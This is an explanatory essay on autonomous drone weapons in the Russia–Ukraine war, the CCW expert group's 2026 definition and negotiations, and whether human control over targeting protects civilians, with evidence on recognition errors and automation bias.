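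These limits suit Ukraine because they still work under jamming, since a drone can keep time and estimate its position on board. They also leave a record of who approved which area. The position estimate drifts without an outside reference, so Carey would bar a drone from any cell where its likely error was too large. He concedes that drawing the map correctly, and keeping it correct as the battle moves, "is the real work".

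Along much of the front, this could work reasonably well against vehicles. Most civilians have left the worst-hit strips, and a drone that searched there briefly and only for tanks would come close to what the ICRC wants to permit. Crimea is a much harder case because about two million people live there, and even a remote airbase has civilian roads nearby. Ukraine would have to say where its test drones may search before anyone could judge whether the area was empty of civilians.

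The ICRC's concern about soldiers who surrender would apply even on a battlefield without civilians. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones near Chasiv Yar that "everything it sees will be killed". By his account, the crew had no video from the drones and learned that they had hit a truck as well as the soldiers only by flying other drones in afterwards. The crew would not have known if one of the soldiers had raised his hands.

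### Whether one side's tests justify the other's

Russia's tests give Ukraine a military reason to develop the same weapons. But neither country's tests give the other a legal justification, because an army's duties towards civilians and captured or wounded soldiers still apply when its enemy violates its own.

It is also unclear which country is responding to the other. Russia was first to equip its drones with machine vision, in 2023, but if Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, Ukraine let drones choose human targets about two years before Russia began its reported tests in Zaporizhzhia. Each government can therefore pick a starting date that makes it appear to be catching up with the other. Small Wars Journal expects this competition to spread beyond the two countries. It argues that if one army fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences,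 and fighting could escalate faster than anyone can intervene.

The two armies still differ morally, because Russia could end its need for these weapons by ending the invasion, while Ukraine would lose territory and people if it stopped defending itself. It is therefore unreasonable to ask Ukraine alone to give them up. This argument is much weaker against a ban that also bound Russia, because such a ban would remove the threat Ukraine cites if Russia obeyed it.

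### What Ukraine says about international rules

Ukraine has accepted general principles and avoided detailed obligations. It takes part in the CCW talks and has supported resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal, which does not name the resolutions. Ukraine and 45 other countries also signed an American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration is not binding, so signing it created no legal obligations for Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing* reported that the defence ministry considered it telling that Russia had not signed.

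CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that Ukraine's government had refused to regulate military AI so that developers could respond quickly to needs at the front. UNITED24 Media, which belongs to Ukraine's official fundraising platform, wrote in August 2026 that the country had no official policy on autonomous weapons.

The same article reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. Small Wars Journal instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the ministry is buying modules that use AI for final-stage guidance. UNITED24 Media's version also fits better with an interceptor that Fedorov announced for use against Russia's Shahed attack drones. According to prm.ua, the interceptor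 automates 95% of the process, but an operator picks the target and gives the order to attack.

If the ministry follows this rule, a treaty that required a person to verify every target would put Ukraine at little disadvantage, as long as Russia accepted it too. The Crimea tests suggest that the ministry has either made an exception or reads the rule loosely. Fedorov does not expect human pilots to remain in charge for long. He told The New York Times that systems that attack targets independently would come next, followed eventually by battles between autonomous drones.

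## Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon

Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still decides whether to strike. Russia could say the same about the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, because a person chose the petrol station and programmed the flight. Governments therefore have to settle what counts as a human decision to strike before they can agree on which weapons to regulate.

The September text contains the first definition that the CCW's expert group has agreed on by consensus. If the drone worked as Ukrainian officials believe, it probably meets that definition, though Russia could argue that an exception applies.

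### Mandate, date and legal status

The parties to the CCW set the group's task in 2023. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on their annual meeting repeats the mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as those that opposed one. The parties had hoped for a result by the end of 2025.

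Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. From the second session of 2024, the delegations worked on his "rolling text", a draft he revised as talks went on.

Reports date the agreement to 4, 5 or 6 September. On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 in the evening, according to the United Nations transcript. Diplomats do this so that a meeting that overruns still counts as taking place on its last scheduled day. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The date of 6 September comes from later coverage such as The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva*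 (2026), although that article also says states reached agreement overnight. The official date is therefore 4 September, but the delegates almost certainly finished after midnight.

The text is not legally binding. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse it and decide by consensus on future work. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and that the word "must" in it only reflects duties a state already has. Türkiye also said the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. Other governments need not share that reading, but it helps explain how a state that opposes a treaty could accept the text.

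### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in paragraph 25. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the main sentence and calls it a mixed success.

It begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so the camera, computer and explosive need not be in one casing. Until the last week, the drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch replaced that phrase because delegations understood it differently, and said the meaning was the same. EJIL: Talk! doubts this. A military weather station was not functionally integrated with a missile battery that can fire without its data, but the two can certainly operate together. The new wording may therefore cover more equipment, though it makes no difference for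 a drone that carries everything on board.

The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", where engaging means attacking. India had wanted to cover only systems "designed to" do this, which would have let a government argue that it had built its weapon for another purpose. Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the opposite understanding: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing."

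The attack must also be of a kind "that results in loss of life". The main sentence of the December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), did not include this condition. In the 31 August debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch proposed adding "lethal force" because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. South Korea and Australia supported him. Panama objected that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked about a civilian who lost a limb but survived. Stop Killer Robots had wanted to drop the word "lethal".

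A subparagraph addresses most of Panama's concern by keeping any weapon capable of killing within the definition, even when a particular attack only injures people or destroys objects. The lethality condition excludes devices that could hardly kill anyone, such as a drone that catches other drones in a net.

Finally, the weapon must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December draft ruled out intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted phrase omits the tasks, so it is less clear which interventions count. It is also unclear who counts as operating the system. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, notes that the American directive defines an operator as someone "who operates a platform or weapon system". An officer who plans an attack from headquarters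 might not fit that definition.

Under another subparagraph, a weapon stays within the definition even if people have programmed a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but falls outside it if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Delegations argued over the order of those words. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", which Bangladesh said would make clear that a human had determined each target in the group. In den Bosch refused, because the word "group" would then add nothing. Under his version, a drone falls outside the definition if an officer chooses a convoy and lets the drone pick the truck. American policy is much the same on this point.

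On 4 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood this exception. The attackers must have determined the grouping themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to attack, the exception does not apply. No delegation disputed this when he invited comments, and Colombia later asked that future work build on it. But it is a chair's statement and not part of the paragraph, so a government could still argue for a wider exception.

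Brazil and Ireland also worried about delays between choosing a target and attacking it. If a drone attacks six hours after an officer chooses the target, the officer's assessment may be out of date. In den Bosch's proposal of 31 August would require attackers to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. His explanation on 4 September covered the group of targets but not the moment of engagement.

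### Prohibitions and human control

A weapon that meets the definition is not automatically illegal. The text prohibits some weapons and sets rules for the rest, and governments describe the prohibitions very differently. At a meeting of the parties a few days after the text was adopted, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France called the prohibitions clear. Brazil said that the final version had weakened them and no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba complained that prohibitions had disappeared.

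These descriptions are compatible if the text mainly forbids what humanitarian law already forbids, because France can call such a rule clear and Cuba can still object that it adds nothing. The text leaves out the ban the ICRC had requested on weapons that target people.

The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and it lists measures for exercising them. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", but the United States, Brazil and Singapore all spoke of "control and human judgement" when they discussed the final version. In the later phrase, "human" describes only the judgement. This was probably a concession to American diplomats, who had opposed the term "human control" in March.

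Italy said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye read the text as not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. An officer who sets the area, time and type of target before launch could therefore claim to have exercised control, even though the weapon then selects its own target. The text leaves armies to decide how much judgement and control is enough.

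Other paragraphs cover legal reviews, accountability and ways to reduce risk. In den Bosch said the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

### What the drafts lost

The July draft of the text was stronger. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to preserve that draft as a baseline. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

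The July draft had dropped the December draft's rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Of all the changes, this one matters most for Zaporizhzhia, because an army following the December draft could not have sent an autonomous drone to look for propane tanks, even if soldiers were using the petrol station.

On 3 September, in den Bosch removed another paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing among other things. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing duties seem weaker. He left the matter for future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

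The requirements of predictability and reliability were still in the text at that point. In den Bosch had added an explanation of the terms because some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law. Both requirements were removed in the last day and a half. Human Rights Watch found that the final version also leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and international law other than humanitarian law.

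Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria confirmed that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The public record does not show who asked for each cut, because in den Bosch moved the talks on human control to an informal meeting. On 3 September the American delegate did say that the main remaining work was to state legal principles accurately and to clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. Russia said that several points needed fine-tuning.

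The American concern was reasonable, because governments disagree about whether the law requires a weapon to be explainable. But the group could have described the law accurately by labelling such requirements as good practice instead of deleting them.

The cuts do not make any attack lawful, because the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks still apply, as Panama pointed out. They mainly affect later negotiations, where supporters of a treaty would have to win back language that had been in every earlier version of the rolling text, according to Brazil. Traceability would especially help investigators, who do not appear to have a record of the Zaporizhzhia drone's last seconds.

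In den Bosch defended the result as "monumental". He told the parties that it was nobody's preferred outcome and that every delegation had made difficult concessions, but that these were not a loss because work would continue. Germany had also wanted more, but called the text excellent given how easily the process could have failed.

The campaigners' verdict is closer to his than their criticism suggests. Human Rights Watch calls the report "significantly watered down" but still considers it a good enough basis for negotiations. Both assessments are fair. After failing for a decade to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, the group now has a usable definition, but it achieved much less on what armies must do with these weapons.

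### The definition applied to four weapons

A drone with last-stage lock-on falls outside the definition because the pilot has determined the specific target. It still falls outside if the radio link then fails or the tracking software mistakenly switches to a bus.

The drone would be harder to classify if the manufacturer added a search mode. It would then be capable of selecting targets on every flight, whether or not the pilot used that mode. If the main sentence and the exception are read together, as in den Bosch asked, the drone counts as autonomous when it searches for targets itself but not when a pilot marks the target. An inspector could not tell from the drone alone which kind of attack it had made.

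The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. Russia could argue that a person chose the petrol station as the target and that the propane tank was only the point of aim. Armies can attack a whole installation, and a missile programmed to hit a factory may use its camera to find a particular corner of the roof without anyone thinking that it has selected its own target.

The opposing argument is that the planners chose a site and a type of object, and the software selected the particular object to attack. If a gas lorry had pulled in a minute before the drone arrived and the software had recognised its tank, the drone might have attacked it, although the planners could not have known the lorry would be there. The features that identify a propane tank are "characteristics" in the sense of the definition, and programming a weapon with them does not exclude it from that definition.

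Russia's fallback argument would be that the tanks at that station were a "specific group of targets". That could work if the planners had identified the tanks beforehand, for example on a satellite photograph, and the software could not attack anything else. Bangladesh's preferred wording would have made the argument harder, because the planners would have had to identify each tank individually.

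The case for calling the drone an autonomous weapon is stronger than the case against. Ukrainian investigators describe code that lists kinds of object to recognise and attack, which suggests the drone was given a class of targets rather than particular tanks. Under In den Bosch's statement, a weapon that chooses targets within a class meets the definition. The drone would qualify even if its software had not found a tank before the crash, because the capability is enough. If the investigators are wrong and the drone could only fly to a fixed point, it was not an autonomous weapon.

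Choosing a site is closest to choosing a target when the site is small and contains only one matching object. An officer who sends a drone to an isolated airstrip with a single parked aircraft has in effect chosen the aircraft. An officer who sends one to find fuel tanks in a city district has decided very little about what it will hit. The petrol station falls somewhere between these cases, depending on how many objects the software might have recognised there and how much the planners knew about them.

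**A loitering munition that homes on radar** circles over an area until it detects the right type of radar, then dives on it. If the crew has chosen only the area and the type of radar, the munition is autonomous. It meets the condition about loss of life because it can kill the people operating the radar.

If the crew has identified one radar and the munition can attack only that one, the exception applies. But if another radar of the same type might switch on nearby and draw the munition away, the crew has not determined the target. A long wait adds the difficulty that Brazil and Ireland raised. Under in den Bosch's proposal of 31 August, the crew would have had to choose the moment of attack as well as the radar.

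**An automatic ship-defence gun** meets the definition when it is in automatic mode, even if a supervisor can stop it. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the gun could hit a crewed aircraft, even if a navy uses it to shoot at missiles, which have nobody on board.

Czechia warned on 31 August against automatically including in the definition defensive systems that must react very quickly to incoming threats. The group did not adopt an exception based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The definition therefore covers ship guns, but navies may keep them if they follow the rules in the rest of the text.

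### Türk's phrase and the word "further"

Türk called for a ban on weapons that can kill "without human involvement". Diplomats usually use a different definition. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the CCW debate focuses on weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets "without further human intervention". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common version of this definition to the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

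The word "further" means that only human involvement after activation counts. Earlier steps, such as building the weapon, choosing the site and ordering the launch, do not make the weapon less autonomous. Türk's phrase has no such starting point, so taken literally it excludes any weapon that a person has helped to aim or launch.

| Weapon | September text | "Without further human intervention" | "Without human involvement", taken literally |
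|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with last-stage lock-on | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, as a pilot marks the target | Not covered |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, as Ukraine describes it | Probably autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered, as a person chose the station |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered, as a crew chose the area |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered, as a crew switched it on |

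Read literally, Türk's ban would not cover the Russian drones he had just described as "fully autonomous". He must have meant that no human was involved in choosing the target. A treaty would have to state this explicitly, because a government that wanted to keep such a drone could otherwise cite the person who programmed the flight as evidence of human involvement.

The usual formula also has a gap when a pilot flies a drone for the first ten kilometres and gives up control before it starts searching for a target, because a person has intervened after activation but not in the choice of target. The September text handles this case better because its exception depends on whether people determined the target, not simply on when they last touched the controls.

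## Whether human control protects civilians

A human pilot over Zaporizhzhia might have seen people near the petrol station and turned away. The case for human control depends on pilots doing this often enough to save lives. The strongest evidence against this comes from the same war, in which Russian pilots along the Dnipro river chased and killed people they could see were civilians.

### The drone attacks along the Dnipro

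The fullest account is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a three-member panel that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. Investigators interviewed 91 people from the Ukrainian-held bank of the river in Kherson region and examined more than 300 videos of attacks, most of which were footage from the drones' cameras that Russian Telegram channels had published. They established where 124 of the videos had been filmed, then traced and interviewed some of the victims.

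The videos are unusually good evidence of intent because they show roughly what the pilot saw. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, on people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the places and times of the attacks it investigated.

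A second report, by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), followed in October. It drew on another 226 interviews and more than 500 videos, although these totals include separate research on deportations. The known range of the attacks had grown from about 100 kilometres of riverbank to more than 300, across Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Pilots had also used one drone to break a hole in the roof of a house and the next to drop an explosive through it.

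The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes by intentionally attacking civilians and civilian objects. It also found two crimes against humanity, murder and the forcible transfer of population, because the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of a coordinated policy. It found that the primary purpose of the attacks was to spread terror. The Commission's chair, Erik Møse, said the pilots "are really pursuing human beings", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia using drone strikes to drive Ukrainian civilians from their homes*.

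Every type of short-range drone used in these attacks had a live camera. One was the Molniya, and a reportedly autonomous version of it crashed in Zaporizhzhia. The piloted and autonomous versions can therefore be compared, and the piloted version has a documented record of use in attacks on civilians.

The findings have limits. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions or let it into occupied territory, so the Commission could not reach a conclusion about alleged Ukrainian drone attacks there. The casualty figures come from Ukrainian local authorities. The videos come from people who were proud of the attacks, and a pilot who saw a civilian and flew on would have had no reason to publish one. The evidence proves that many pilots chose to kill civilians, but not what share did.

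Software would not necessarily have spared these people either. The Telegram channels repeatedly announced that "any transport in the red zone", which covered a large part of Kherson and its surroundings, was a legitimate target. An army could give an autonomous drone much the same instruction, and software that recognises vehicles would carry it out without a willing pilot for each attack. Human control failed to protect civilians in Kherson because the people in control wanted to hit them or had orders to. If the same commanders had set the target types for autonomous drones, there is little reason to think fewer people would have died.

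### Whether pilots can be punished, or refuse

Advocates of human control can reply that a pilot who murders someone can be found and tried. The Commission identified individual pilots, their units and their chain of command. In June, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ten Russians identified over drone "safari" attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast* (2026) named ten men from one Russian regiment. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, has declared them suspects in their absence.

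Convictions are much rarer. *Ukraine*, an article from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, describes the first one in Kherson region. In June 2025 a court sentenced Stepan Suminin, a 22-year-old corporal, to 12 years in prison in his absence. He had dropped a grenade from a drone beside a man in civilian clothes who was walking with his wife, and had told his brother that "any male person is a target". At the time of the article, prosecutors had opened 3,339 cases over drone attacks in the region, and his was the only conviction of its kind. The head of the regional war crimes department said it was extremely hard to identify pilots, who may be 5 to 15 kilometres from the place they hit.

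Suminin's case is also weaker support for human control than it first appears, because prosecutors relied heavily on his messages to his brother and his commander. Someone who launched an autonomous drone might send similar boasts, and investigators could use them to find him.

A pilot's camera makes it easier to prove what he knew. Suminin could not plausibly say that he had expected the drone to find a truck, but the crew of an autonomous drone could, and there might be no video to contradict them. Human control therefore improves the chance of proving that a killing was deliberate, if the killer can be identified. The deterrent effect is doubtful. The attacks intensified in 2025, although most of the suspects' names came out later, and a Russian soldier who stays in Russia has little to fear from a Ukrainian court.

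A pilot can also refuse to attack civilians. Suppose a commander wants to attack a market and has ten pilots. If two refuse, he can order the other eight to do it, but anyone he asks may tell others about the order. With autonomous drones, he needs only a small crew, who don't have to see the people they kill. This is a reasonable argument for keeping pilots even in a brutal army. But the Commission's account of the attacks includes no pilot who refused, and nobody appears to have counted how often pilots refuse, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

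### How well software recognises targets

When an army is trying to obey the law, the question is whether people or autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes, and people make terrible ones. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook the driver's ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The crew had a clear picture and plenty of time, but the Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things, had led to the mistake. Governments that praise the precision of autonomous weapons are right that human control doesn't prevent errors of this kind.

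Showing that software would do better, however, requires test results from conditions like those of war. Few are public, and the most useful ones are some years old. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures for Maven, the American military's program for finding objects in images and other sensor data. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software managed about 60%, and under 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The drop in snow is more informative, because it shows that an officer who relies on a system's average accuracy can badly misjudge how it will perform in the next day's weather.

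In 2021, an American general described an experiment with a similar result. The Air Force had trained a program to find a single missile seen at an angle, then gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores implied about 90%. A commander who trusted the scores would have had no warning of the errors.

People can also deceive such software on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to reach a sensor that engineers had spent days training to detect them. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight. A human guard would probably have noticed a moving box. Software that has learned what people look like when they walk may also fail to notice a civilian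 who is crawling, carrying a mattress or lying wounded.

The reports from Ukraine are newer but less precise. One officer said experienced pilots spotted targets the software missed, but this is a remark rather than a measured error rate. The September trial tested steering towards targets pilots had already chosen, not whether the software could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

Most of these results concern missed targets, which matter mainly to the attacking army. Civilians are in more danger when the software makes the opposite error, such as mistaking a bus for a military truck. A system that rarely misses targets can still make this second error often, and a manufacturer that advertises "95% accuracy" may have measured only missed targets.

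### People who approve what a machine suggests

A government might let software find targets and have a person approve each one. This should catch some errors, as long as the person checks each target properly. But people may accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The standard military example involves American Patriot air defence crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot system wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than on spotting false alarms. A person made the final decision but had little time or independent information with which to overrule the machine.

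More recent experiments suggest that lack of time is only part of the problem. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. Before the final decision, a robot gave them random advice, and they changed their minds in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance. That is a worrying result for human review, though the figures won't transfer directly to a drone unit, because the volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake.

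Training may reduce over-reliance on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Giving crews only a two-day introduction to a targeting system might therefore make them more likely to over-rely on it.

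Reports from Gaza describe something similar in an actual war. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine quoted unnamed intelligence officers on a program called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the requirement for human approval gave civilians very little protection.

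A treaty that only required a person to press a button could leave civilians about as exposed as before. To protect them, the person would need time, information that doesn't come from the weapon's software, and permission to say no.

### The missing comparison

None of this measures autonomous weapons in use. A fair comparison would need records of many attacks by autonomous and piloted drones in similar places, showing what each drone hit and how often each type broke off an attack. No army has published such records. The public evidence consists mainly of three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a developer's account of two soldiers near Chasiv Yar, and tests in Crimea whose results Ukraine has not released.

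Casualty statistics don't show whether human control protects civilians. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) counted at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026. Short-range drones killed 68 people and injured 380, accounting for 19% of all casualties. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55%, and glide bombs 18%. The summary sorts casualties by type of weapon but has no separate figure for autonomous weapons.

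Most of October's civilian casualties came from long-range weapons and glide bombs, which usually fly to a place that someone has chosen in advance. A rule about target selection by software would have changed little for those victims.

### An illustration with 1,000 vehicles

Even good test results would not be enough for a commander to predict how many civilians his drones would hit, because that also depends on who is in the search area. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

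Suppose the software correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. An army uses it to search two roads, each with 1,000 vehicles. On a busy road far behind the front, 5 of the vehicles are military. On a supply road near the front, 500 are.

| | Busy road | Supply road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 5 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles | 995 | 500 |
| Military vehicles flagged (95%) | 4.75 | 475 |
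| Civilian vehicles flagged (2%) | 19.9 | 10 |
| All vehicles flagged | 24.65 | 485 |
| Military share of those flagged | 4.75 ÷ 24.65 = 19% | 475 ÷ 485 = 98% |

The software works equally well on both roads, but about four out of five vehicles it flags on the busy road are civilian because there are so many civilian vehicles to misidentify. A drone that attacked a flagged vehicle there at random would probably hit a civilian one.

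Moving the drone from the busy road to the supply road would raise the military share of flagged vehicles from 19% to 98% with the same software. The software would have to be far more accurate to achieve this on the busy road. Finding every military vehicle there would raise the share only to 20%, and halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 32%. To reach 98%, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000, a rate 200 times lower than in the example.

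Limits on place and time therefore matter as much as accuracy. Time matters because traffic changes. If the convoys leave the supply road overnight and families start using it to escape, a drone launched on the evening's information will by morning be searching a road much more like the busy one. Limiting the search to 20 minutes would prevent that, but a better camera would not.

Human review can also help if it is more than a formality. If a reviewer on the busy road rejects nine out of ten false alarms and keeps all the correct ones, about two of the 6.7 approved vehicles are civilian. The military share then rises from 19% to 70%, but it stays at 19% if the reviewer approves everything.

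Despite the 98% figure for the supply road, the software flags ten civilian vehicles there, and all ten would be hit if the army attacked everything it flagged. The example assumes the same error rates on both roads. In practice, they would change with dust, darkness and the local models of truck. If the software mistook one type of minibus for an army vehicle, it might flag every minibus of that type.

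### What recognition leaves out

In the example, each vehicle is either military or civilian. Many real objects, such as the propane tanks at a petrol station, can't be sorted this way from a camera image. Software might identify the tanks correctly every time, even through smoke and at night, and still fail to determine whether attacking them is permitted.

Whether a strike on the fuel station is lawful depends on facts the picture doesn't show, such as whether an army is using the station's fuel and how many people are in the flats next door. If soldiers had filled their trucks there in the morning and moved on by noon, the station might no longer be a lawful target, although its fuel tanks would look the same.

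The same problem arises on a much larger scale with energy sites. In October 2026 the Commission of Inquiry found that Russia's continuous attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure included the war crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). A drone that recognised electrical transformers perfectly would have made such attacks more effective. People had made the error before any drone took off, by deciding to treat the transformers as targets.

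## Whether a treaty can bind the states that build these weapons

Limits on where an autonomous weapon may search, and for how long, protect civilians only if armies accept them. When the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, about 100 states wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. By the time the conference ended before dawn on 21 November, its members had agreed to write an instrument but had not agreed on whether it would be binding.

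Most states could still make a treaty without those three governments. It would restrain its members and might slow the spread of autonomous weapons, but it would not by itself stop Russia from launching another drone like the one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

### Five days in Geneva

On the first day, António Guterres asked delegates by video to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. He had written in August that negotiations "must begin now", so this request was slightly softer, perhaps to leave room for a compromise.

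By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Campaigners' more familiar total of 130 must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

The conference had trouble starting. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported a dispute over the rights of observers. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. These were probably part of the same dispute, because rules of procedure determine what observers may do. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the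 official final document.

The United States came to the conference arguing, in a paper of 4 November, that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. They said states should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of discussing them again. Another proposal in the conference papers allowed two years for a protocol.

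| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

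The two-year proposal had majority support early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all its main parts. On Friday the talks passed their six o'clock deadline. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Russia kept raising objections and minor amendments, while Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, pleaded with delegates not to leave "with empty hands".

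Løvold describes how the text shrank overnight. The majority first gave up a plain "protocol" for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption too. At about 2 a.m., the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

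Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from talk in the corridors. But the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the most important change. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports him saying that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

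The change of verb in the mandate did less damage than one would expect from the hours spent on it, because governments also negotiate non-binding declarations. Still, a delegation can now more easily say later that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more, because with those words in the mandate, a state would have found it hard to argue that the instrument should contain only advice.

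### What the mandate requires

The decision asks the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but, like the group's previous mandate, leaves the nature of that instrument open. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the instrument should set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them, and the group must also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing.

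The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties in November 2027, and the group will deliver its report in 2028. The report must recommend a legal form for the instrument and address whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700.

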